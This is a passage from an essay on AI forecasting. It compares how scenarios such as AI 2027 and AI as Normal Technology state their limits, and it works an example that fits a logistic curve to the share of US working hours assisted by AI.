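| AI as Normal Technology | effects on society | products, habits and institutions | already, and for decades |
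| Machines of Loving Grace | progress in biology | experiments that have to run in sequence | from the start |

AI 2027 does better on this test than its reputation suggests, though the limit on its robots takes effect very late. Narayanan and Kapoor state their limits clearly but give no date by which anyone could show they were wrong.

A less dramatic scenario can also pass the test. Suppose a writer claims that AI will never assist with more than half of American working hours, because the rest of the work is physical or needs a person. The AI-assisted share rose from 4.1% in 2024 to 6.3% in mid-2026, before the dip in August. A logistic curve through those two figures, with a ceiling of 50%, reaches about 17% at the end of 2030 and 45% in 2041. The 17% is close to the 18% that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expects for 2030. If the share has reached 30% by then,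 the writer has the speed wrong and should doubt the ceiling too.
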